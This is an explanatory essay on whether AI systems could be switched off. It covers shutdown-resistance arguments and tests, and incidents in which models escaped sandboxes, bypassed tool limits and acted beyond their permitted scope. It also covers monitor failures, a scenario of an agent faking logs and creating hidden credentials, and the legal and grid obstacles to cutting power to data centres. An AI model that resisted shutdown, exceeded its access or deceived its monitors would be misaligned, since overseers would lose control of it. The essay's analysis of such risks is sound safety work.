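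The same method could guard against particular abilities. If engineers worried about the system gaining unrestricted access to the web, they could set up a public page that triggers shutdown whenever anyone visits it, and tell the system about the page. A system that gained access would use it to visit the page. Conitzer compares the arrangement to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

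He raises many of the objections himself. The system might choose a destructive way of shutting itself down, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stayed off. It might be able to manipulate people but not to leave the inner sandbox, and then the valve would stay closed when it should open. The operators might also respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the system, until it was both dangerous and unable to reach the button. Better engineering of the system would not answer this last objection, because it is about what people do.

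A model's training could also interfere with Conitzer's goal. Developers do not write a goal into a modern language model as a line of code. They can put it in the instructions, but earlier training still influences what the model does. A model that had learned to complete every task might postpone its shutdown until it had finished the second-choice work.

Designers of a system that accepts shutdown must also decide whose orders count. A system that stopped for anyone would be easy to sabotage, while one that questioned every order might question a genuine one in an emergency. Thorstad worries that the technical solutions proposed so far impose a high "safety tax" by making systems perform worse. Companies will be tempted to skip these solutions if they doubt that the danger is real.

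### Whether the system would have such a goal

Russell's claim is about systems with "more or less any definite objective", so it does not cover systems without one. A chatbot can answer a request for a recipe without needing to protect itself afterwards. Some philosophers doubt that AI systems will generally behave as if they were maximising anything.

Developers still have a commercial reason to build systems that pursue goals. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that an AI agent must be strongly goal-directed to complete tasks with many steps reliably. Customers want agents that try another method when the first one fails, and the same persistence could lead an agent to treat a stop order as an obstacle. Systems may therefore be goal-directed to different degrees, so Bostrom's argument would fit some better than others.

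Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI systems pursue goals, but still finds two premises missing. A system may have many goals, and staying on might help with one while conflicting with others, such as respect for what people want. Predicting what the system would do would require knowing all its goals and how it weighs them.

His other missing premise concerns catastrophe. Showing that a system would avoid shutdown in many ordinary situations does not show that it would do so when its own actions were about to destroy humanity. Such a disaster would badly set back many goals, including any that involve human welfare. The claim that the system would still avoid shutdown must therefore assume either that it places no value on what the disaster would destroy or that its other goals outweigh that loss.

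These objections weaken the claim that almost any capable system would resist being switched off. They are less reassuring to someone who fears a misaligned system, because training may not have given that system the respect for people that would stop it from resisting. The two sides mostly disagree about how likely training is to fail in this way. The coffee robot example cannot settle that disagreement, because the robot has only one goal.

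### Laboratory tests and real websites

In the newest tests, reported in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), seven leading models obeyed the great majority of shutdown requests. Overall non-compliance ranged from 0.8 to 3.6 percent, depending on the setting. No model complied in every scenario, however, and the worst failed to comply 11.7 percent of the time in one setting.

Critics doubt that such results reveal much about a real emergency. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on stopping AI agents, objects that studies of shutdown resistance rely on stylised dilemmas, that the models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how often models resist shutdown in ordinary use. Suspicion could bias the results in either direction, since a model might resist because the contrived scene seems to invite it, or behave better than it would if it thought nobody was watching.

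Thorstad points out that the most comprehensive earlier study involved harmless work, so no model had to choose between finishing its task and preventing a disaster. A model that keeps working after being told to stop may have misunderstood which instruction takes priority. Other researchers eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply, or why the request had been made. This favours an innocent explanation for much of the behaviour, although the model still fails to stop when the cause is a misunderstanding.

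Anthropic attributes an earlier model's blackmail attempts in tests to internet text that depicts AI as evil and eager to survive, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company says newer models no longer behave this way. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the earlier model was imitating stories, and its behaviour is weaker support for Omohundro's claim that goal-seeking agents arrive at self-preservation by themselves.

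Events on real websites avoid the problem of artificial scenes, although many of them began in tests. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
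- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and leaving the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effect.

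None of the four categories consists of a model resisting shutdown or copying itself to another computer. The last two are still relevant to the self-preservation argument because the models met a barrier and found a way past it, and an agent that treated an off switch the same way would be dangerous. But a limit on a web tool is a much smaller obstacle than a person trying to stop the system, and the cases do not show that Claude would treat the two alike.

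Anthropic considered these actions much less severe than the intrusions it had disclosed that summer. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, whereas the newest of the three stopped. Anthropic found no sign that any model had deliberately tried to escape, copied itself out or pursued a goal of its own.

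The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face had gone further, exploiting a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. The UK AI Security Institute also recorded behaviour less innocent than acting on a mistaken belief about the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately switched on internet access for its tests of Claude Mythos 5, and that the model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

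Anthropic later found a fourth intrusion and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found no other case as severe. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, which Claude itself carried out. Such a search is good at finding careless behaviour that leaves obvious traces, but it would be less reliable against the patient, secretive system that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

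Anthropic's response also bears on their complaint that developers explain warnings away. In July, the company halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found transcripts suggesting that Claude had reached the internet. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for internal evaluations after the October cases. Both steps were prompt, but neither required Anthropic to withdraw a product from paying customers.

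## The dispute over switching off machines that society depends on

A company that halts a test loses some research time, but withdrawing a system that hospitals and power companies have built their work around would hurt many other people, who would have good reasons to object. Some writers conclude that a society can become unable to switch off its machines even if none of them resist, because a shutdown would do too much damage. Others answer that even a ruinous shutdown may be justified if leaving the machines running would lead to permanent harm.

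### From Butler to gradual disempowerment

Samuel Butler, the novelist whose forecast Wiener thought was coming true, was a young sheep farmer in New Zealand when he raised the problem. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* dated 13 June 1863, he described machines as a new kingdom of life, evolving much faster than animals and plants. He thought people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves.

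Butler expected people to become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and probably to live better than before. The machines would treat people kindly because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He saw this shift towards serving machines happening already, as more men each day spent their working lives tending machinery.

Butler proposed that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against" machines, with no exceptions. He wrote that anyone who called this impossible only proved that "the mischief is already done" and that people had made something they could not destroy. The letter is partly a joke, and Butler also remarks that his contemporaries would love to see two steam engines mate. But his reply to the objection contains the whole dependence argument, in which the machines do nothing to defend themselves and people spare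 them because they can no longer live without them.

Butler returned to the idea in *Erewhon*, his 1872 novel about an imaginary country. He later recorded that the book began with the 1863 article, according to *Butler and Mesopotamia*, a reader's letter in The Press about his years in New Zealand. The Erewhonians follow the article's advice only in part. A professor's treatise persuades them to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a limit they settle on after a long argument over a washerwoman's mangle, but they keep the older machines. The narrator hears that the civil war over machinery halved the population.

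The best-known modern argument that society could not switch off machines it depends on comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, who killed three people and injured 23 others with bombs over 17 years. The Washington Post (1995) printed his manifesto after he offered to stop killing if a newspaper published it. In one passage he imagines machines that do everything better than people. He expects people to let the machines make more of their decisions because the results are better, without anyone deciding to hand over power and without the machines seizing it. Eventually the decisions that keep society running will be too complex for people to make intelligently, and people will be so dependent on the machines, he wrote, "that turning them off would amount to suicide".

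Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the passage to many technologists in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which names the passage's author only on the next page. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy called the attacks murderous. He still saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage", because it describes harm that nobody intends. He compared such harm to the overuse of antibiotics, which has bred resistant bacteria.

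Joy was right to judge the passage separately from its author and from the rest of the manifesto, in which Kaczynski urged readers to wreck industrial society. *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society* (1996), a partly sympathetic essay in the anarchist magazine *Fifth Estate*, objected that the manifesto contradicted itself, because people already depend on machines and so "it is precisely this suicide that the Unabomber advocates". Kaczynski acknowledged that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, since the world could no longer feed itself without advanced technology. He wrote that freedom and dignity mattered more to many people than a long life, but the people who would have starved had not agreed to that exchange.

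In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues named the slow loss of control "gradual disempowerment" and explained it more fully. They argued that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI systems can do these things instead, that reason to serve people weakens, and votes and purchases may have less influence too. Gruetzemacher cites their work in describing a kind of accidental loss of control, in which people depend on AI for so long that they lose survival skills or control over infrastructure, or cannot collectively decide to shut the systems off. The difficulty of deciding collectively adds to Kaczynski's argument. Every country might be better off if all of them stopped using the systems, yet none might be willing to stop first.

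### How a working switch becomes unusable

An invented power company can illustrate the steps of the argument:

1. **Each delegation pays.** The company lets an AI system decide which power stations to run. Bills fall, and its competitors copy it.
2. **Skills lapse.** The company stops training people to do this work, and those who remember how to do it retire.
3. **The system outgrows understanding.** Because the AI can handle them, the company connects hundreds of thousands of batteries and solar panels that no human team could balance.
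4. **Stopping costs more than continuing.** Switching off the AI would now black out the region for weeks. Leaving it on costs almost nothing today, even if it has begun to do things nobody wants.

The third step does the most lasting damage because it changes the grid itself. The company could still hire and retrain staff after the second step, but after the third, people could no longer run the grid by hand, and the company would have to rebuild it in a simpler form before it could manage without the AI. Gruetzemacher calls the general process "slow capture" and expects it to take years.

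These steps are not inevitable, though the incentives behind them are real. A regulator could refuse to connect equipment that people cannot run in an emergency, just as it can require spare generating capacity that seldom earns money. Companies can also maintain skills through practice. Sienicki and Sienicki think the important question is whether people could reverse a delegation in practice, whatever their formal rights. The power company could find out by running without its AI for one day a year, since a failure would at least reveal the problem on a day the company had chosen.

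Kaczynski's word "suicide" also covers very different shutdowns. He thought modern technology was so unified that people could not keep some of it without keeping most of it, so he saw only one possible shutdown. But losing AI systems is much less dangerous than losing electricity, unless the AI systems run the electricity supply and nobody else can. Judging how close today's services are to depending on AI in this way requires evidence about particular services, which his argument does not provide.

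The speed of a shutdown also matters. Kaczynski allowed that in a gradual breakdown the population could shrink more through fewer births than through more deaths, although he thought an orderly retreat unlikely because supporters of technology would resist it. A society that was slowly losing control might have decades to rebuild its fallbacks and then switch the machines off safely. It would not have that time if a rogue AI was already spreading.

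Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a legal argument for regulating AI, warn that shutting down AI built into power grids, communications and finance might disrupt civilisation. They quote a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models promptly. When using that ability, developers would have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. That wording left open how much disruption would be too much. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

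### Matching the shutdown to the danger

Gruetzemacher proposes that the danger used to justify a measure should be roughly as great as the damage the measure would do. His three classes of response follow from this rule and differ in severity by about an order of magnitude. Within each class he recommends different measures for a rogue AI and for an accidental loss of control, such as a runaway interaction among many AI agents.

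| Class | How far the response goes | Against a rogue AI | Against an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, compulsory human approval |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing hardware | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
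| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Cutting power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries |

Circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset, are suited to accidents. Stock exchanges already use them to halt trading when prices plunge, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings leave the safe range. Circuit-breakers work when the danger comes from processes that reinforce each other, because breaking the connection between them ends the danger. A rogue AI would adapt to each obstacle, so Gruetzemacher proposes responding to one with a series of deliberate steps, each needing approval from a higher authority than the last.

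He expects the jump from class 0 to class 1 to be abrupt. An incident too big for one data centre would probably involve many copies or many agents, so shutting down two or three buildings would seldom be enough. Class 2, the highest class, would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water.

The rule is sensible, but it has to count the harm a rogue AI could do, not just the harm it has already done. A capable system might do little visible harm until it was ready, so officials would usually be too late if they waited until the damage matched that of a power shutdown. For class 2, Gruetzemacher therefore compares the near-certain disaster a shutdown would cause with the threat from the AI, which officials could only estimate. They would also have to judge whether the shutdown would work, which the rule leaves out.

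### A worked illustration

The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison works. Suppose officials are considering a worldwide power shutdown to stop a rogue AI.

- Without a shutdown, there is a chance *q* that all 8 billion people die.
- A shutdown kills 4 billion people whatever happens. The real figure would depend mainly on how much food people could grow and distribute without industry.
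- The shutdown stops the AI with chance *r*. If it fails, the 4 billion survivors still face the chance *q* of being killed.

Doing nothing leads to 8*q* billion deaths on average. Shutting the machines down leads to 4 + 4*q*(1 − *r*) billion. The two are equal when *q* = 1/(1 + *r*).

If the shutdown is certain to work, it saves lives on average only when the chance of extinction is above one half. That threshold rises to two thirds if the shutdown has an even chance of working, and to 91 percent if it has one chance in ten. Officials who doubted that the shutdown would work would therefore need to be surer of the danger before ordering it.

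The result is very sensitive to the death toll. If the shutdown kills *D* billion people, the break-even point is *q* = *D*/(*D* + *r*(8 − *D*)).

| Deaths from the shutdown | Break-even chance of extinction if the shutdown is sure to work | Break-even chance if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 1 billion | 13% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 50% | 67% |
| 7 billion | 88% | 93% |
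| 8 billion | 100% | 100% |

Taken literally, Kaczynski's "suicide" corresponds to the bottom row of the table. If turning off the machines would kill everyone, no danger could justify it, because the shutdown could not save anyone. In the higher rows, a shutdown can be dreadful and still be the better choice, so the dependence argument doesn't refute the case for an extreme shutdown. It does give a reason to expect the death toll from a shutdown to rise as people hand over more work to machines, until officials could hardly ever establish that the danger was great enough to justify one.

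### Losses that the death toll leaves out

The calculation includes only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, while the survivors of a shutdown could have descendants. This difference is central to the idea of existential risk. Druzin and colleagues quote Bostrom's view that "[e]ven a small probability of existential catastrophe could be highly practically significant".

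Suppose extinction would prevent 92 billion future lives as well as kill the 8 billion people alive now, and that a shutdown would still kill 4 billion people but prevent no future lives if it stopped the AI. The break-even chance then falls from 50 percent to 4 percent if the shutdown is sure to work, and from 67 percent to about 8 percent if it works half the time. Assuming more future lives would lower these figures further. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing people from being born is the same kind of loss as killing them, so some would reject including future lives in the calculation.

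It also assumes that civilisation would recover. A society that lost half its people and most of its industry might never rebuild, or the survivors might die out. If future generations make up most of the sum, the decision depends mainly on the chance that the shutdown itself would cause permanent ruin. If that chance were 5 percent, a shutdown that was sure to stop the AI would be worth ordering only if the AI had more than a 5 percent chance of causing permanent ruin. If the shutdown had only a 50 percent chance of stopping the AI, the threshold would rise to between 9 and 10 percent.

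Sienicki and Sienicki's distinction between recoverable and permanent disasters fits this comparison. They count a catastrophe as existential unless people survive, civilisation keeps or can rebuild enough of its capacity, and people keep or can regain a real say in their future. They add that failing to recover by some date does not prove a loss permanent, so even years afterwards officials could not tell which kind of disaster they had caused.

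Druzin and colleagues use the precautionary principle to argue for regulating AI early. Under this principle, governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a threat of irreversible harm. The principle would be less helpful once an emergency had begun, because a worldwide power shutdown could also do irreversible harm. It would then count against both shutting off the power and leaving it on, a difficulty its critics have long pointed out.

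The calculation changes again if the machines would not kill anyone. In Butler's letter people live comfortably as something like livestock, and gradual disempowerment could leave them alive and well fed. Counting deaths alone could then never justify a shutdown, so any case for one has to put a value on self-government. Suppose someone considers permanent disempowerment half as bad for each living person as death. A shutdown that kills 4 billion people would then do as much harm as it prevents, even if disempowerment was otherwise certain and the shutdown was sure to prevent it. Including future generations would strengthen the case for a shutdown, since they would be born into the same condition. Kaczynski valued freedom so highly that he was ready to accept mass death for it. Others would rather be comfortable and powerless than see billions die, and more evidence about the machines could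 not settle that disagreement.

### False alarms and waiting for proof

Here *q* is the probability of disaster given everything officials know when the alarm sounds, which may be far lower than a good detector's accuracy suggests. Suppose a rogue AI certain to kill everyone appears, on average, in one year out of 1,000. A detector never misses it, but goes off by mistake in one year out of 100. Over 1,000 years, there would be roughly ten false alarms and one real one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is only about 9 percent.

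The fewer people a shutdown would kill, the more false alarms are acceptable. If a shutdown kills 4 billion people, acting on that alarm would cause far more deaths than ignoring it, even though the detector is right about 99 years in 100. Ignoring it would lead to about 700 million deaths on average. If a shutdown killed 100 million people, acting would be better. Ten mistaken shutdowns would kill a billion people in total, but the shutdown in response to the real alarm would save almost 8 billion.

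Gruetzemacher recognises the danger of false alarms. He considers automatic circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for class 2, and requires very high confidence and approval at the highest political level before a shutdown. But he doubts that officials could become that confident quickly, and they may not have much time. The system may spread while they gather evidence, which would make a shutdown less likely to work.

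Invented numbers again show how bad this could be. Early on, officials put the chance of extinction at 40 percent and are sure that a shutdown would work. The shutdown would kill 4 billion people, so it would save lives on average only if the chance of extinction were above 50 percent, and they wait. A month later they put the chance of extinction at 70 percent, but the AI has spread and a shutdown has only a 30 percent chance of working, which raises the threshold to 77 percent. On these estimates, shutting down would not have saved lives on average on either date, even though the danger was serious throughout. If preparation had cut the deaths from a shutdown to 1 billion, it would have been justified on both dates.

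One response is to decide in advance when to shut the machines down. Gruetzemacher suggests that infrastructure operators may need instructions to shut it down by default if they cannot reach anyone in authority. He also thinks automatic triggers with extreme thresholds might be useful if a loss of control had left people unable to respond properly. Either arrangement would protect against a rogue AI that cut off or deceived the decision-makers. But a severe solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack could also cut off the authorities, and a shutdown triggered that way could turn the disruption into a catastrophe.

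### Whether preparation would deter a machine

Leaders may threaten a shutdown they would never dare to order, and a rogue AI that understood this could ignore the threat. Gruetzemacher argues that preparation would make the threat credible, because leaders are more likely to act if they know the public can survive the consequences. A system planning to take control would then be less certain of success and might not try.

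Leaders who saw a 30 percent chance of extinction, and were sure a shutdown would work, would not order one if they expected it to kill 4 billion people. They would if they expected it to kill 1 billion, because a shutdown would then be worth ordering at any extinction risk above 13 percent. Stores of food and medicine and backup power supplies would reduce the deaths and make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, which could alter a machine's plans without changing the machine.

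Gruetzemacher also wants to protect the ability to shut machines down. Power stations and grids would keep a physical means of rapid shutdown that hacking could not bypass, and two people would have to identify themselves in person to restart them. Robots would need regular coded permission from equipment under human control, much like the chips in Nitzberg's proposal. These measures would make a shutdown more likely to work, and food stores would reduce the number of people it killed.

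Deterrence works only on a system that understands the threat and has something to lose. Gruetzemacher therefore limits his claim to rogue AI, because a runaway process with no plan cannot be deterred. He also expects that a system may take large risks if it knows its developer will soon replace it. Such a system would lose little by failing, so the threat might be weakest when the system is most dangerous. A more patient system could undermine the preparations, for example by persuading people that their expensive manual fallbacks are wasteful. Gruetzemacher supports the deterrence claim by reasoning and does not test it on any AI system.

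Making shutdowns easier would also create risks. Leaders who knew the public could survive one might order it on weaker evidence, and a government could use the same switches against its opponents. Gruetzemacher himself says a recovery that concentrated power would be inadequate, even if it restored the infrastructure.

The case for preparing is stronger than the case for deterrence, because food stores and manual fallbacks would save lives in a shutdown even if they had no effect on how machines behaved. Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to begin, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He writes that no state has acted on that research.

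## Whether a system in known data centres could be cut off in time

Most of the deaths in those calculations come from blacking out whole regions. Cutting off one data centre would kill few people or none, provided nothing vital runs there, so officials could justify it on much weaker evidence. The easiest case for pulling the plug is therefore a dangerous system running on identifiable machines in a country whose government wants it stopped.

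Even when a system's data centres are known, the difficulty is cutting it off quickly enough. The weights of a large model might take up about a terabyte, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send them out of the building in about 13 minutes. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether the US authorities could quickly cut the electricity to such a system. They concluded that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law", and that the equipment might make even a lawful order ineffective.

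### What keeps a data centre running

A large data centre usually takes its electricity from the grid through its own substation. If the supply fails, a bank of batteries between the substation and the chips can carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The generators can then run for as long as they have fuel. Operators commonly keep enough on site for a day or two and arrange deliveries in case they need more. This equipment would also keep the servers running if the government deliberately cut the grid supply.

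A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site running on generators would use about 25,000 litres an hour, or some 20 tanker loads a day. Police could stop the site by turning back the tankers, but it would keep running until its own tanks were empty.

Some data centres would stop sooner without grid power. An operator can leave backup generators out of a hall used only for training, because a training run can restart from a saved file. But companies usually give better backup power to the servers that answer customers, and a rogue AI would be more likely to be running on those.

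Other sites may have no grid connection to cut. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the research firm Cleanview counted 59 data centres whose owners plan to generate electricity on site with gas turbines, generators or fuel cells. Together they would have a capacity of about 90 gigawatts. Local opposition and doubts about reliability may stop some of them, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, already runs 35 turbines in Memphis, according to the AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*. To stop a site that ran entirely on gas, somebody would have to close a valve on the pipeline, which may have a different owner and regulator.

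### When data centres lost the grid

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, has had several large disconnections. In July 2024 equipment failed on a transmission line there, and 60 data centres drawing 1,500 megawatts switched to backup generators at once. Quartz (2026) takes these figures from an incident report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid. Harvard's Belfer Center gives the same figures.

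In February 2025, 40 data centres together stopped drawing 2,000 megawatts from the grid, according to Gadget Review's *What Happens To The Power Grid*. The article quotes Mike Bryson of PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, asking what would happen if the loss were 3,000 megawatts. A loss of that size happened in 2026. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes data centres dropping 3,000 megawatts within seconds. ZURB, a design company, puts the drop at 3,100 megawatts in about 30 seconds, after a power line went down outside Washington. 404 Media reported that lights flickered in homes as far away as Chicago.

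In these events, the data centres stopped drawing power from the grid, but many of their servers kept running. The events also showed that a sudden disconnection can harm other people. Grid operators have to balance supply and demand every second, and losing a large customer leaves them with surplus power. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026), one AI training campus can draw as much power as a mid-sized city. A government that ordered a whole cluster of campuses off the grid at once could cause the regional blackout it was trying to avoid. The grid operator would have to plan the cut and carry it out in stages, which takes time.

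Some recent emergency measures resemble shutdown powers but leave data centres running. In October 2026 the US government issued an order to prevent blackouts, which allowed a power distributor to direct its largest customers to their backup supplies (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). A data centre that obeys such an order relieves the grid but keeps computing. The same month, federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden during shortages (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*).

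US officials have mostly used emergency powers to keep the electricity on. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from closing old coal plants. A 2025 Texas law, however, requires regulators to set standards for disconnecting very large customers during grid emergencies, according to Particle News. That gives Texas utilities a reason to install the switches and practise using them. But the law was written for electricity shortages, and a disconnected data centre could still start its generators.

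### Six rungs from monitoring to the grid

Colgan and colleagues make disconnection from the grid the last of six escalating responses because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Rung | Action | Who would act | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system's behaviour | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
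| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials voluntarily | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts or access keys that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
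| 5 | Force other companies to disconnect it from networks | Internet carriers, exchanges and the owner of the building | They miss one connection, or the legal powers prove unsuitable |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

The first rung has already failed in practice. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez. Scribner reports that OpenAI has since rebuilt its monitoring and says the new version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Responders must now pause an agent's activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Thirty minutes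 is quick for a large company, but longer than the 13 minutes a copy might need.

Monitoring at Anthropic has gaps too. The company tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so the results do not show how likely the monitors are to catch a real one, but they suggest that a developer should plan how to respond to trouble that somebody else discovers first.

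Cancelling credentials, on the second rung, requires a complete list of them. Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials that their operators did not know about.

The third rung has the best recent evidence in its favour. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites a news report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that had worried the government.

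This shutdown affected AI products with paying customers, and it worked even though Anthropic objected to the order. However, the conditions were favourable because Anthropic could withdraw access by itself and neither model was trying to stay on.

On the fourth rung, the operators of many data centres can press an emergency power-off button, installed for fires, that cuts the batteries and generators along with the mains. The utility can cut only the mains. This is the kind of local cut-off that Vermeer called trivial. If officials can get a cooperative technician to the button, they have little need of rung six.

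Cutting the network connection from outside is slower. A big data centre may have fibre-optic cables from several carriers, all of which would have to disconnect their own, and one missed cable could be enough for the system to keep operating elsewhere. The disruption would be far smaller than in a network shutdown, because the rest of the country would stay connected.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why officials might reach the last step. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, the system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. A capable rogue AI could cause all four deliberately by deceiving the people responsible and giving them false data, even though the four would be unlikely to happen together by chance.

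### A rogue agent in rented space

To show how the ladder could fail, Colgan and colleagues imagine a system that is dangerous but far from able to destroy civilisation. They chose a moderate danger because officials facing the end of civilisation might ignore the legal obstacles.

In the scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model and trains it further to carry out cyber operations for paying clients. The firm runs the agent in a colocation centre, a building where many companies rent space for their computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It collects payments disguised as consulting fees and changes its methods faster than the defenders can respond.

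The less drastic ways to stop the agent all fail. The agent gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. It creates new credentials through the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a full list of them. The developer of the original model set terms for what the firm could build but kept no control over the modified agent or its hardware, so the developer cannot switch the agent off.

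That leaves the owner of the building, who can reach the computers but may know the firm only as a customer that pays its bills. Turning off the entire building would also shut down the other tenants' computers. Cutting power to only the firm's racks would be much better, but investigators would need to know which racks those are.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which an order to cut the electricity could fail today, including difficulty finding the agent's hardware, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Backup power is the easiest of these to deal with if officials can send people into the building. Finding the hardware is harder, because a rogue AI could run in places that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those where it could have been made.

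*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems confined to data centres as relatively straightforward, but says that tracking down a rogue AI could be very difficult or effectively impossible. In the paper's more pessimistic case, many copies are running on consumer hardware or hijacked computers.

The Brown scenario also assumes that the agent cannot quickly set itself up somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug will probably fail if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Their scenario is invented, so it cannot show how often an incident would stay in one place long enough for a court to act.

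### Who may order a shutdown

US electricity law has no procedure for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people elsewhere, as Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains. Officials could go to court, which Colgan and colleagues consider the realistic route when companies refuse to act, but the agent might copy itself before the court ruled.

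Lawmakers in several places have considered more direct powers.

| Place | Measure | Whom it reaches | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies that offer costly AI systems to others | A bill; still in committee in mid-September |
| California | Senate Bill 1047 | Developers of the most powerful models | Vetoed in 2024 |
| European Union | AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models | In force, but some duties start later |
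| United Kingdom | Amendment to a cybersecurity bill | Data centres and the AI systems in them | Rejected by the government |

The AI Kill Switch Act, which the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026 with a Republican co-sponsor, is the most detailed proposal. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it and shut it down. After consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to do any of these things. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, confirm that it had obeyed, and accept an inspection. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime.

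An order would require a "covered incident", such as unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. Officials would not have to wait for deaths, because it would also count if a system interfered with a lawful shutdown, concealed an action from a monitor, or pursued a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. But a company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is far too long if the government is relying on that report to find out.

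The bill's exclusion of anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" could cause trouble, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could answer that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but a company's lawyers might use up valuable hours disputing this.

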